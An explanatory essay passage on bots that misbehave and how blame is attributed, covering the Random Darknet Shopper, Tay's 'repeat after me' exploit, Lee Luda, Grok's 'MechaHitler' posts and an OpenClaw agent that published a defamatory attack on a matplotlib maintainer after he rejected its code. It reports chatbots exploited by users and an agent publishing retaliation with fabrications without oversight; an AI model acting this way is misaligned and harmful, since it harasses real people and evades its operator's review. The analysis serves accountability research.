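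The artists fixed the market, the budget, the frequency of purchases and the delivery address, but left the choice of item open. On their blog, quoted by ZME Science, they counted more than 16,000 listings on Agora. Sellers could add and withdraw goods at any time, so even if the artists had read the whole catalogue, they could not have known what the program would be able to buy the next day.

The bot's sixth order was ten yellow ecstasy tablets from Germany, which cost $48 and arrived vacuum-sealed in foil inside a DVD case. The gallery displayed them with the other purchases, which included cigarettes from Moldova and a set of master keys for communal gates in Britain. EPFL's *Random Darknet Shopper*, an exhibition text from the technical university in Lausanne, gives a total of twelve items.

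On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office seized the entire work, including the laptop that ran the program. Its stated purpose, quoted by Sophos (2015), was to destroy the drugs so that they could not endanger third parties. The office tested the tablets, found MDMA and destroyed them. It returned everything else three months after the seizure, as Dazed reported, and dropped the case.

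The artists summarised the prosecutor's reasons on their blog, and Vice quoted the summary at length. The prosecutor found that possessing the ecstasy had been "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" about the questions the exhibition raised, and that the public interest in those questions justified exhibiting the drugs despite a small risk to third parties. Both reasons concern keeping and showing the tablets, so the prosecutor could let the exhibition pass without deciding whether running a program that might order drugs counts as ordering them. Smoljo had never blamed the program, and told the Guardian that "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code".

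Vice thought it possible, "maybe even likely", that the Shopper would have ended up obeying the law, since by its count twelve of thirteen purchases were legal. That is hard to accept. The haul also included a scan of a fake Hungarian passport, counterfeit jeans and the Moldovan cigarettes, which CoinDesk called contraband. Even if drugs had made up only a small part of Agora's stock, the risk would have mounted with each order. If a share *p* of the affordable listings are drugs, the chance that *n* random purchases include at least one is

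1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A bot that makes twelve random purchases has a 46 per cent chance of buying at least one drug if one listing in twenty is a drug, and a 72 per cent chance if one in ten is.

The artists could not have predicted the tablets specifically, but they expected something like them. They had consulted a lawyer before the opening and worried, among other things, that gallery staff might have to collect illegal parcels from the post office. They could have excluded drug listings with a few lines of code, but chose not to because the work was about leaving the purchases open. After the tablets, they let the program place six more orders. In late 2015 they restarted it on another market, AlphaBay, for a show in London. Its first purchases there were a fake Lacoste shirt and a pair of devices for mining bitcoin, according to Naked Security's *Robot that was "busted" for buying drugs on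 the Dark Web*.

The Shopper is therefore a clear example of the mechanism, but a doubtful example of an accident because its makers half wanted trouble. Jeffry van der Goot, a developer in Amsterdam, did not want trouble, but in February 2015 the police questioned him about a Twitter bot he owned. According to Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police*, the bot took random chunks of his own tweets and tried to join them into new sentences. It replied to another bot with a sentence that sounded like a threat and mentioned an upcoming event in Amsterdam.

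The bot drew only on van der Goot's own tweets, and presumably none of them was a threat. Suppose he had once written "I could kill for a coffee" and, on another day, "Can't wait to see everyone at the festival on Saturday". Joining the first part of one to the second part of the other gives "I could kill everyone at the festival on Saturday". A bot that splits 1,000 tweets in two this way and allows every pairing can produce a million sentences, of which its owner wrote 1,000. Checking the source tweets offers little protection, because this kind of threat appears only when the bot joins two harmless pieces.

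Van der Goot deleted the bot at the request of the police. The programmer, who was based in France, apologised to him and reported being scared. In a tweet reproduced in the essay published by Data & Society, van der Goot wrote that he couldn't really blame the police for "having to take it seriously". The details all come from him, and Splinter allowed that the story might be a hoax.

### Learning from users after release

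The documented mechanism that made Microsoft's Tay abusive is narrower than the explanation in most accounts, which is that users taught it to be. Part of that mechanism may not have been learning.

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a nineteen-year-old American girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), its engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and added material by professional comedians. They deliberately did not fix the language Tay would use later. Microsoft's pitch, reprinted in Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

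Within hours Tay was posting that Hitler had been right. Microsoft suspended the account after about 16 hours and more than 95,000 tweets. That is around 100 a minute, too many for anyone to read as they went out.

A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) tried to work out how Tay came to post abuse, using tweets and threads from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Users of the board began baiting Tay at 11:00, but for almost six hours they got laughs and no lasting change. At about 16:50 somebody discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later another user posted instructions on the board. According to the blogger's reconstruction, most of the worst tweets came from this command, and users then shared them as screenshots that did not always show the prompt.

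A bot doesn't learn a sentence by repeating it on command. The words go straight from the current input to the output, and the bot's memory and trained parameters can stay unchanged. A sign of learning would be the same words appearing later in a reply to somebody else. The blogger first wrote that this had happened with Tay, but looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim the same day. That is a fairly good reason to take the reconstruction seriously, though the blogger had no access to Tay's code and could be wrong.

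IEEE Spectrum maintains that Tay absorbed some of the trolls' language and used it unprompted. It cites Tay's answer when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." No one had told Tay to repeat that. But the blogger read it as an ordinary misfire by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text, which seems at least as plausible. People had been linking Hitler with atheism in online arguments for years before Tay, so the phrase could easily have come from the training data.

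Microsoft apologised on 25 March and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it is still not publicly known whether an engineer wrote the repeat command or Tay learned it. The blogger guessed that a developer had added it for testing and nobody had removed it, and soon found the same command in the rules of ALICE, an older chatbot. If the guess is right, Tay's worst moments came from a fixed rule rather than from anything it had learned.

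A less famous bot is a better example of the learning route, though the evidence is thin because it comes from an anonymous comment by the bot's developer, which the blogger reproduced. The bot became casually racist a day or two after its launch, and the developer traced this through the logs to a single vitriolic user. The developer left it running to see whether it would recover. After some months of other conversations, it was much less racist but still lapsed from time to time, so one person's messages were still affecting what it wrote to everyone else.

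Microsoft could have foreseen Tay's problems. In 2014 Anthony Garvan had made *Bot or Not?*, a guessing game with a bot that learned from earlier players, and it also went wrong once Reddit users discovered it, as NDTV recalled during the Tay affair. Microsoft had prepared for some abuse. Tay had a prewritten response about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, but apparently no filter for racist terms. Its successor, Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019, refused to discuss politics or religion and told users who persisted "im better than u bye".

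### Patterns absorbed from training data

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. Luda had the persona of a twenty-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. Then screenshots circulated. According to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021), Luda had told one user that it "really hates" lesbians, had used a racial slur for Black people, and had answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them".

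More is known about how Luda worked than about how Tay did, because South Korea's privacy regulator investigated Luda. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* sets out the findings. Scatter Lab trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had exchanged on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The company had collected them through its earlier apps Text At and Science of Love. It also built a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which Luda selected its replies.

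By this description, Luda never composed a sentence. Scatter Lab had fixed the persona and every possible reply, leaving open only which reply would follow which message. Luda was therefore close to a scripted bot, except that nobody had read the script, which would take a person more than three years without sleep at one second per message.

Even someone who carefully reviewed the database of replies might have approved the worst ones. "Yuck, I really hate them" is harmless in a text to a friend about mushrooms, but it became hateful when the model matched it to a question about trans people. The model had learned patterns of reply from billions of private messages, some of which very likely expressed contempt for minorities. The racial slur was easier to catch, since a search of the database should have found it.

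At first the company defended the bot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 106* lists an early Korea Herald report, headed with the claim that people had harassed Luda and taught it hate speech, in which the chief executive, Kim Jong-yun, predicted that the bot would "socialize in time". The regulator's findings suggest that the hate speech had another source. Users could ask leading questions, but Luda took its replies from a store of other people's messages. Within days Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service, and Kim promised to fix its weaknesses.

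In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab a total of 103.3 million won, about $92,900, or some 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used. Jo's report, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, details the eight violations. They included processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent, collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's permission, and failing to delete the data of former users. The company's terms mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that this wording would not lead anyone to expect their private messages to be used in a chatbot. The company had also posted 1,431 of the messages, including first names and locations, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

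The regulator penalised Scatter Lab for how it had obtained and handled the messages, not for hate speech. Civic groups did petition the national human rights watchdog about Luda's language. About 400 people sued over their data in January 2021. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court gave judgment in a class action over the data, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

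### Instructions that a model applies too widely

Grok is a language model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It is also the name of an account on X (formerly Twitter) that replies when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and stopped the account from replying in text.

In a statement on 12 July, xAI apologised and traced the posts to an update that had restored outdated instructions and been active for 16 hours. Its engineers tested variations of the instructions to find the lines responsible, and xAI named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to be engaging and to reply "just like a human".

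One of Grok's instructions was to reflect the tone of the conversation, and none told it to express hatred. Whoever wrote that instruction was probably thinking of jokes and slang. Following it means making a friendly remark in a thread about tomatoes, but posting more antisemitism in a thread already full of it. xAI said the model had put matching the thread ahead of responding responsibly or refusing. The company had chosen the wording of the instruction, but it had not determined which threads users would summon Grok into, or how much weight the model would give to tone when it conflicted with everything else in its training.

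This account calls for caution. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but an instruction has no effect until a model interprets it, and models differ. In the Columbia experiment on Moltbook, Maverick's rules encouraged it to take positions, but it mostly asked more questions. On 6 July, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line on 8 July but did not list it among the three causes. Outsiders also had no way to repeat the tests.

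They could see that line only because of an earlier failure. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions so that people could check them. Whoever made the change presumably wanted that response only when the topic came up, but Grok gave it almost everywhere.

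Grok caused further embarrassment in November 2025, when it declared Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed adversarial prompting. A more serious episode followed around the turn of 2026, when users had Grok turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. X restricted the function in January after an international outcry. Unlike in the earlier cases, the users got what they wanted. MJ Rathbun's attack might be another case of an instruction applied too widely, but only if the agent's operator did not ask for it.

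### Where the cause can be found

The Shopper and the Amsterdam bot did things their owners could not have predicted, although neither bot learned. Random choice from a large enough range is sufficient to make a bot unpredictable. Even a Shopper that always bought the newest listing under $100 would probably have bought drugs eventually. Choosing at random mainly prevented anyone from steering the purchases, whereas people deliberately steered Tay.

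When something goes wrong, the cause is harder to find in a bot that has learned, because its code shows only how it learns. The Shopper's code, by contrast, contains an instruction to pick a listing at random, which fully explains what it did. The anonymous developer found the source of the racism in the logs, not the code. Scatter Lab could have looked up each of Luda's hateful sentences in its database, but why the model matched a sentence to a particular question depended on its trained parameters, which nobody can read as rules. xAI had Grok's instructions in plain English and still needed experiments to find out which lines had caused the problem.

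This also affects repairs. If the artists had removed every drug listing from the Shopper's choices, they would have known that it would buy no more drugs, as long as the market labelled its goods correctly. A company that retrains a language model or rewords its instructions can only test it on many inputs and conclude that the fault has become rare.

Whether a bot learns has less effect than one might expect on how well its maker could have foreseen the trouble. The Shopper's purchase was purely random, yet it was the easiest of the five cases to anticipate. In each case, the maker could more easily have foreseen the kind of act than the specific act.

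| Route | Case | Foreseeability | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from an open list | Random Darknet Shopper, 2014–15 | High: the artists took legal advice about drugs beforehand | Exclude drug listings, or have a person confirm each order |
| Random draw from an open list | Amsterdam text bot, 2015 | Low for one post, higher over thousands of them | Check finished sentences, since checking the source tweets is not enough |
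| Learning from users | Tay, 2016 (how much it learned is disputed) | High: an earlier learning bot had gone wrong in a similar way | Remove the repeat command; keep users' messages out of what the bot learns until someone has checked them |
| Patterns in training data | Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Fairly high for slurs, low for harmless replies that became hateful in context | Search the database for slurs; test replies to questions about minorities before launch |
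| Instruction applied too widely | Grok, July 2025 | Moderate: hostile threads are common on X, but each line looks harmless by itself | Try each change of instructions on hostile threads before release; restore the previous version if it fails |

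## Telling a bot's own acts from its operator's

The operators of Tay, Lee Luda and Grok were publicly known, so investigators could start by asking why the bot had gone wrong. When an agent's operator is anonymous, investigators first have to work out whether an act came from the bot's own operation or from a person directing it, a problem researchers call attribution. This can be hard to settle even after the operator has come forward to explain.

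### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

On the evening of 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun began a long run of activity on GitHub as crabby-rathbun. During the run, it proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. About eight hours into the run, the agent published an essay of about 1,100 words on its own blog accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. It posted the link in the discussion of the rejected code with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026).

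The essay opens by complaining that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to the text reprinted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. This was close to the truth but left out his reasons. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh explained that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than the change itself would have taken him. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

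The agent published an apology before the run ended on Friday morning, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

The press then had its own problems with attribution. Ars Technica withdrew its article on the story and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations it attributed to Shambaugh. 404 Media called MJ Rathbun "the alleged AI agent" and noted that much of the activity on Moltbook had come from people pretending to be bots.

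### The operator's account

For six days nobody admitted to running MJ Rathbun. Then its operator published an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh quoted at length. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it among models from several providers so that no company could see everything it was doing. The switching also makes it hard to know which model wrote the attack.

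The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and set its own reminders for almost everything. They also told it to blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of dealing with messages. After that, they wrote, they mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reactions to its attack, they answered "you should act more professional".

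The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. But between two sentences beginning "I did not", the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A missing "not" is by far the most likely explanation, but the question of whether the attack was the bot's own act depends on this sentence.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they had let the agent run for six more days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

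### The persona file

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. It is recognisably a rewrite of the OpenClaw default, which Wilson and colleagues print in an appendix.

| Subject | OpenClaw default | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "Have opinions. You're allowed to disagree" | "Have strong opinions. Stop hedging" |
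| Conflict | Nothing | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." |
| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)." | Nothing |
| Doubt | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | Nothing |
| Limits | Four separate boundaries, two of them about messages to other people | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

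The two missing warnings cover almost exactly what happened. The default file would have had the agent ask when in doubt about a public act, but the operator's standing reply, "you respond, dont ask me", discouraged it from asking. However, the default that Wilson and colleagues print comes from a version of OpenClaw released in April 2026, two months after the attack, so the warnings may not have been in the file the operator started with.

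Shambaugh can easily see how an agent that has strong opinions and thinks of itself as a god would write a rant about someone who rejected its code. He was more struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get past its training, and this file contains none.

Parts of the file fit the attack poorly. It requires brevity, down to a single sentence if one will do, yet the agent wrote 1,100 words. The instructions also favor charm over cruelty, and the "Only Real Rule" begins with not being an asshole. The agent followed the combative lines and ignored several others, and the file doesn't specify which take priority. The agent might also have ignored the two missing warnings had they been included. One case can't settle this, but researchers could test it by putting a few hundred agents with each file through the same rejection and counting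 the attacks.

### Three explanations

Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave odds for each.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own, with nobody ordering, reviewing or approving the attack, at 75 per cent. The agent already had a blog and regularly posted there. It researched him and wrote posts of about a thousand words one after another, faster than a person could have by hand, and included obvious fabrications. Its prose has the usual marks of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. The statement also uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones. Shambaugh adds that a troll would be unlikely to have the agent apologise and then attack nobody else, and that there was little reason beforehand to expect the story to spread.

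The second explanation, with an estimated probability of 20 per cent, is that the operator ordered the attack, or foresaw and approved it. The operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole statement, including the persona file. They could have messaged the agent at any time, and Shambaugh has no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub. They may have wanted attention or amusement. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token within two hours of the story becoming popular on the forum Hacker News, although Shambaugh suspects that opportunists, not the operator, were responsible.

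The remaining 5 per cent is for the possibility that a human posed as an agent and either wrote the essay or prompted a chatbot for it by hand. Nothing like this attack had happened before, and people had posed as agents elsewhere. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity. The study's figure is actually the share of classifiable accounts that posted at irregular times.

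The best physical evidence is the agent's activity record. Using a method that a reader had sent him, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours without a real break. Hardly anyone stays at a keyboard that long, so a program was almost certainly doing the work. But the record doesn't show whether the operator told the program what to do. An operator could type "hit back at him" in a few seconds, and the instruction would never appear on GitHub.

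The same goes for the speed, the style and the apostrophes. They are strong evidence that a human didn't write the text, but they are little help in telling whether a human ordered it, because an agent told to retaliate would write the same kind of prose just as fast. Choosing between the first two explanations depends mostly on guesses about motive, plus the operator's word. Someone who trusted the operator less than Shambaugh does could reasonably consider the two about equally likely.

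The agent's own account doesn't help separate its acts from its operator's. In a later comment, it wrote that it was told to stop wasting tokens on arguments only after the matplotlib incident, which fits the operator's account. But in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance, and Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight.

### Did the agent rewrite its own file?

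Even if the agent acted alone, either it or its operator could have made it so combative. An OpenClaw agent can normally edit its own persona file, and the default file that Shambaugh quoted in February includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." He therefore splits his first explanation in two. In one version, the operator wrote the file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In the other, the agent changed the file bit by bit, partly in response to what it read, until it had a character that nobody had chosen.

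The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file. Several lines look human-written, especially "Your a scientific programming God!" and the one about supporting the "USA 1st ammendment", because language models seldom make such mistakes. The file also contains an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any change, and the operator had a reason to play down their own part. However, many of the other lines read like AI writing, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

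The misspelt "ammendment" in the passage headed "Champion Free Speech" complicates that last claim. Either the operator wrote the passage and forgot, or the agent copied the misspelling from one of the operator's messages. Either way, the file contains at least some of the operator's words. Shambaugh thinks the operator supplied several lines, the agent added and edited others, and the operator kept "a loose eye on it". A dated history of the file would show who wrote which lines, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

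### Attribution from posting times

The same doubt applied to tens of thousands of accounts on Moltbook. Soon after the site opened, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database without a password. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. As Li recounts, the database also exposed the agents' access keys, and 404 Media found that a person could use the exposed system to post as any agent. A post under an agent's name might therefore come from the agent, its operator or a stranger.

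Few of the registered agents had posted anything by early February, so the famous ratio of 88 to 1 is less useful than the keys for understanding the posts. People could also get round the ban on human posters without stolen keys. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that programmers could get past the site's test for agents, and documented spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

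Ning Li, who works at Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management, looked for a way to sort the accounts from the outside. Because agents check Moltbook on a timer, one left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent whenever they feel like it will make the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

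*CV* = *s* / *x̄*

Suppose two accounts both average one post every four hours. The first has gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The population standard deviation of these gaps is 0.14 hours, and dividing it by the four-hour mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.04. The second account has gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 12, 1.3 and 6 hours, which give a standard deviation of 4.5 hours and a coefficient of about 1.13.

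Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li counted only posts, because an agent can answer a mention at any hour. The method needs at least five posts per account, which excluded 82 per cent of the 55,932 accounts active up to 10 February. Of the remaining 9,838, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear.

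Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, by finding the first account to use certain keywords for each.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism, a joke religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
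| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weak evidence that people had a special role in starting them. Timing was available for only four of the first accounts, and autonomous accounts were scarce overall. Four classifiable accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴).

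The keywords are also broad. "Existence" and "awareness" count towards consciousness, and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The first account to use a word may not have started the craze. A theme's share of posts can fall because the novelty has worn off. Li attributes the fall in "my human" to a disruption to the platform's suggestions, so a steep fall does not necessarily mean that people stopped prompting.

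### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of accounts that humans were known to control, so Li checked the method using the aftermath of the security breach. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, reopened on 3 February and cancelled every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. If irregular timing indicates an attentive operator, accounts with irregular timing should have come back first. Li found that 87.7 per cent of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and presents this as the main validation of the method.

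The result may come partly from how the coefficient of variation was calculated. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, would have eighteen gaps of 4 hours and one of at least 44, which gives a coefficient of about 1.46. Li says the calculation excludes gaps of less than a second but does not mention excluding the shutdown. If the long gap stayed in, even a perfectly regular agent that came back promptly would count as human-influenced, whereas accounts active on only one side of the shutdown would be unaffected. Agents that returned early would then look irregular whether or not a human was directing them.

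The paper also contradicts itself about who returned first. One passage says the heartbeat-driven agents returned before the human operators, and that 47.9 per cent of active accounts looked autonomous from 3 to 6 February, compared with 9.2 per cent just before the shutdown. Both findings could hold if hands-on operators led for six hours and the others then caught up, but the paper's explanation, that unattended agents didn't need reconnecting, conflicts with the cancelled logins. The dates are uncertain too. If the shutdown began on 31 January, as the methods section states, it lasted 68 hours, and only a start on 1 February gives 44.

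Li acknowledges working under "extreme time pressure" with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. Li describes the paper's 226,938 posts as the complete public record, but Feng and colleagues counted more token-minting posts than that on a single day.

Even if the test had worked perfectly, it would have shown only that some operators were paying attention. An operator may notice an outage within an hour but never tell the agent what to write.

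### What irregular and regular timing can mean

Timing had no detectable relation to what the accounts posted. Li compared it with signs of human purpose in the text, such as promotional language and reports of completed tasks, and found an association of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The characteristics of the operators' Twitter accounts were no more closely associated with timing. Li interprets this to mean that timing and content capture separate kinds of human involvement, since an operator can have an agent advertise a token exactly every four hours. It is equally possible that one or both measures have little to do with human involvement.

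An unattended agent can easily post at uneven times, because the model decides at each heartbeat whether it has anything to contribute. Suppose it wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is then

√(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts at one heartbeat in four scores 0.87, which is unclear under Li's thresholds. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. Limiting an agent to daytime hours also raises its score. One that posts every four hours but skips two slots overnight has gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 12 hours, and scores 0.58. Crashes, rate limits and an operator's unpaid bill for the model would also add long gaps.

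Regular timing can show that software chose when to post, but not whether a person chose the message. A spam script's timing is more regular than any agent's. Li found four accounts that produced 32 per cent of the comments collected in the first ten days or so, nearly all of them on a single day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, so Li concludes that one person's script was probably running all four accounts. Very regular timing is evidence of human manipulation in this case, but evidence of autonomy in the main analysis.

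The share of accounts that look autonomous also depends heavily on the test. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, used a different test on data running to June. They took the logarithm of each gap and measured how far a typical gap lay from the account's median, so a single long outage barely affects the result. Of 38,199 accounts that were old enough, had been active without long silences and had posted or commented at least ten times, 30,076 (79 per cent) passed. The study that found 15 per cent covered different accounts and a different period, so neither figure refutes the other. Neither can be taken as the share of Moltbook's agents that acted on their own.

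### What operators do

Lai and colleagues also asked the operators directly. In July and August 2026 they interviewed eleven, and then surveyed 53 operators, recruited more or less separately, whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts. All the interviewees' agents had passed the regularity test, so their timing suggested they were running by themselves.

Their operators had still shaped them a good deal. One started his agent on the cost of food, then widened its subject to finance when it kept responding to the same things. Another gave his agent theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, then was surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it" about. A third used his agent to promote his business and took little interest in the content of its posts, provided that they collected upvotes and nobody flagged them as spam. In the survey, just over half of the operators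 had given their agents material of their own, and 45 per cent had written them a persona. About two thirds changed something at least once a week.

None of this would show up in a posting schedule. The promoter's agent could post every three hours for months without input from him and still pursue his commercial aim in every post. Regular timing is therefore not evidence of who wrote the persona or chose the goal, and much of an operator's influence comes through the persona.

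The researchers also asked the interviewees to put four questions to their agents, and six returned the answers. One agent wrote that it could not post replies without its operator's approval, and that this approval made its agency possible. The operator said there was no approval step and the agent posted automatically every three hours. An agent's description of who controls it is generated text like the rest of its output, which is another reason to give little weight to what MJ Rathbun wrote about its own instructions.

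The interviews have limits. All eleven operators were men, most worked in technology, and people willing to discuss their agents with researchers probably give them more attention than other operators do. Lai and colleagues also point out that Moltbook keeps no record of whether an operator drafted or edited a post, so the researchers had to rely on what operators told them.

### Why both answers can be partly true

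An attack like MJ Rathbun's involves several decisions, and different parties can make them. "The bot did it" and "the operator did it" can therefore both be true, because they can refer to different decisions.

| Decision | Who probably made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To let an agent blog and answer maintainers without asking | Operator | The operator's own statement |
| To make it combative | Operator, perhaps with additions by the agent | Spelling mistakes in the file; no dated history |
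| To attack Shambaugh, and in what words | Agent | Speed and style for the words; mainly the operator's denial for the decision |
| To publish without review | Operator in general, agent in this instance | "you respond, dont ask me" |
| To keep the agent running for six more days | Operator | The activity record |

The attack would not have happened if the operator had not set the agent up to publish unsupervised. But the same setup also produced ordinary posts about bug fixes, so it does not explain why this post was an attack on a named person. The attack required both the operator's setup and the agent's own contribution. 10a Labs use the term "delegated agency" for this, meaning that automated systems carry out instructions people have written, in settings that can produce results no single person controls.

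Operators also direct agents to different degrees. An operator might dictate the essay, ask for "a strong response", answer "respond how you want", or say nothing. MJ Rathbun's operator admitted that "respond how you want" was a typical message. It doesn't order the agent to attack anyone, but the operator who sent it knew the agent was about to respond to somebody and chose not to look.

The exact division between the bot's acts and its operator's matters more to anyone trying to prevent the next attack than to the target. Restoring the warnings in the persona file, or requiring approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person, might stop an agent that acts on its own. Neither would stop an operator who wants the attack, because they can delete the warnings and give the approval. Shambaugh thinks the division matters little to anyone but safety researchers, because personalised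 harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace whichever explanation is right, and for the target that is largely true.

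## Whether a bot can deceive when nobody means it to

A bot's post can give a reader a false belief whether or not anyone directed it to. Suppose the maker who wrote "you are a cheerful gardener" for the language-model bot adds "be warm and friendly". Someone posts "I am very unhappy these days", and the bot replies "I felt the same after my divorce. Planting bulbs got me through that winter." The reader takes comfort in a shared experience that never happened, though the maker only wanted a friendly tone and never thought about divorce.

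On the traditional definition, nobody has deceived this reader. In the philosopher James Mahon's wording, which Haeg quotes in *The Ethics of Political Bots* (2017), deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The reply caused the reader's false belief in the divorce, but the maker did not know about that belief, let alone intend it. Looking for the intention inside the model doesn't help much. As the philosopher John Danaher points out in *Robot Betrayal*, critics already accuse robots of faking intentions, so a definition that requires real ones can't be applied until that dispute is settled.

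The reader may also believe that a person wrote the reply. If the profile reads "gardening bot", the reader has missed the label. But if the account has a human name and a photo of a woman in a straw hat, the maker very likely wanted people to believe a person was writing. So a maker can intend to deceive people about what the bot is without intending any of the stories it makes up.

### Personal political bots

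Haeg uses the intention requirement to defend a kind of bot that most people would call deceptive. The owner of a "personal polibot" writes political messages in advance and has a human-looking account post them. The messages contain no hate speech or false information, and the owner believes them. Haeg compares this to putting up posters or scheduling an email.

Readers of a bot's post will wrongly think that another person holds the opinion it expresses, but Haeg argues that the owner need not intend this. His test is whether the owner would be satisfied if readers recognized the bot and still took the information seriously. An owner who runs a hundred accounts to make a cause look popular fails this test, because the plan depends on readers being persuaded by their false belief. Haeg calls this positive reliance. An owner who doesn't label the account as a bot only because people distrust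 bots relies on the false belief negatively, because readers who knew the truth might dismiss the information.

This distinction seems too generous to the owner, who leaves off the word "bot" because it would drive readers away. Some of those readers would have a good reason to leave, since one person can run any number of accounts. Their mistaking the bot for a person is a means to the owner's end, even if the owner regrets needing it. Haeg concludes only that such a plan is not "so obviously deceptive", and adds that the democratic value of spreading relevant information might outweigh any deception.

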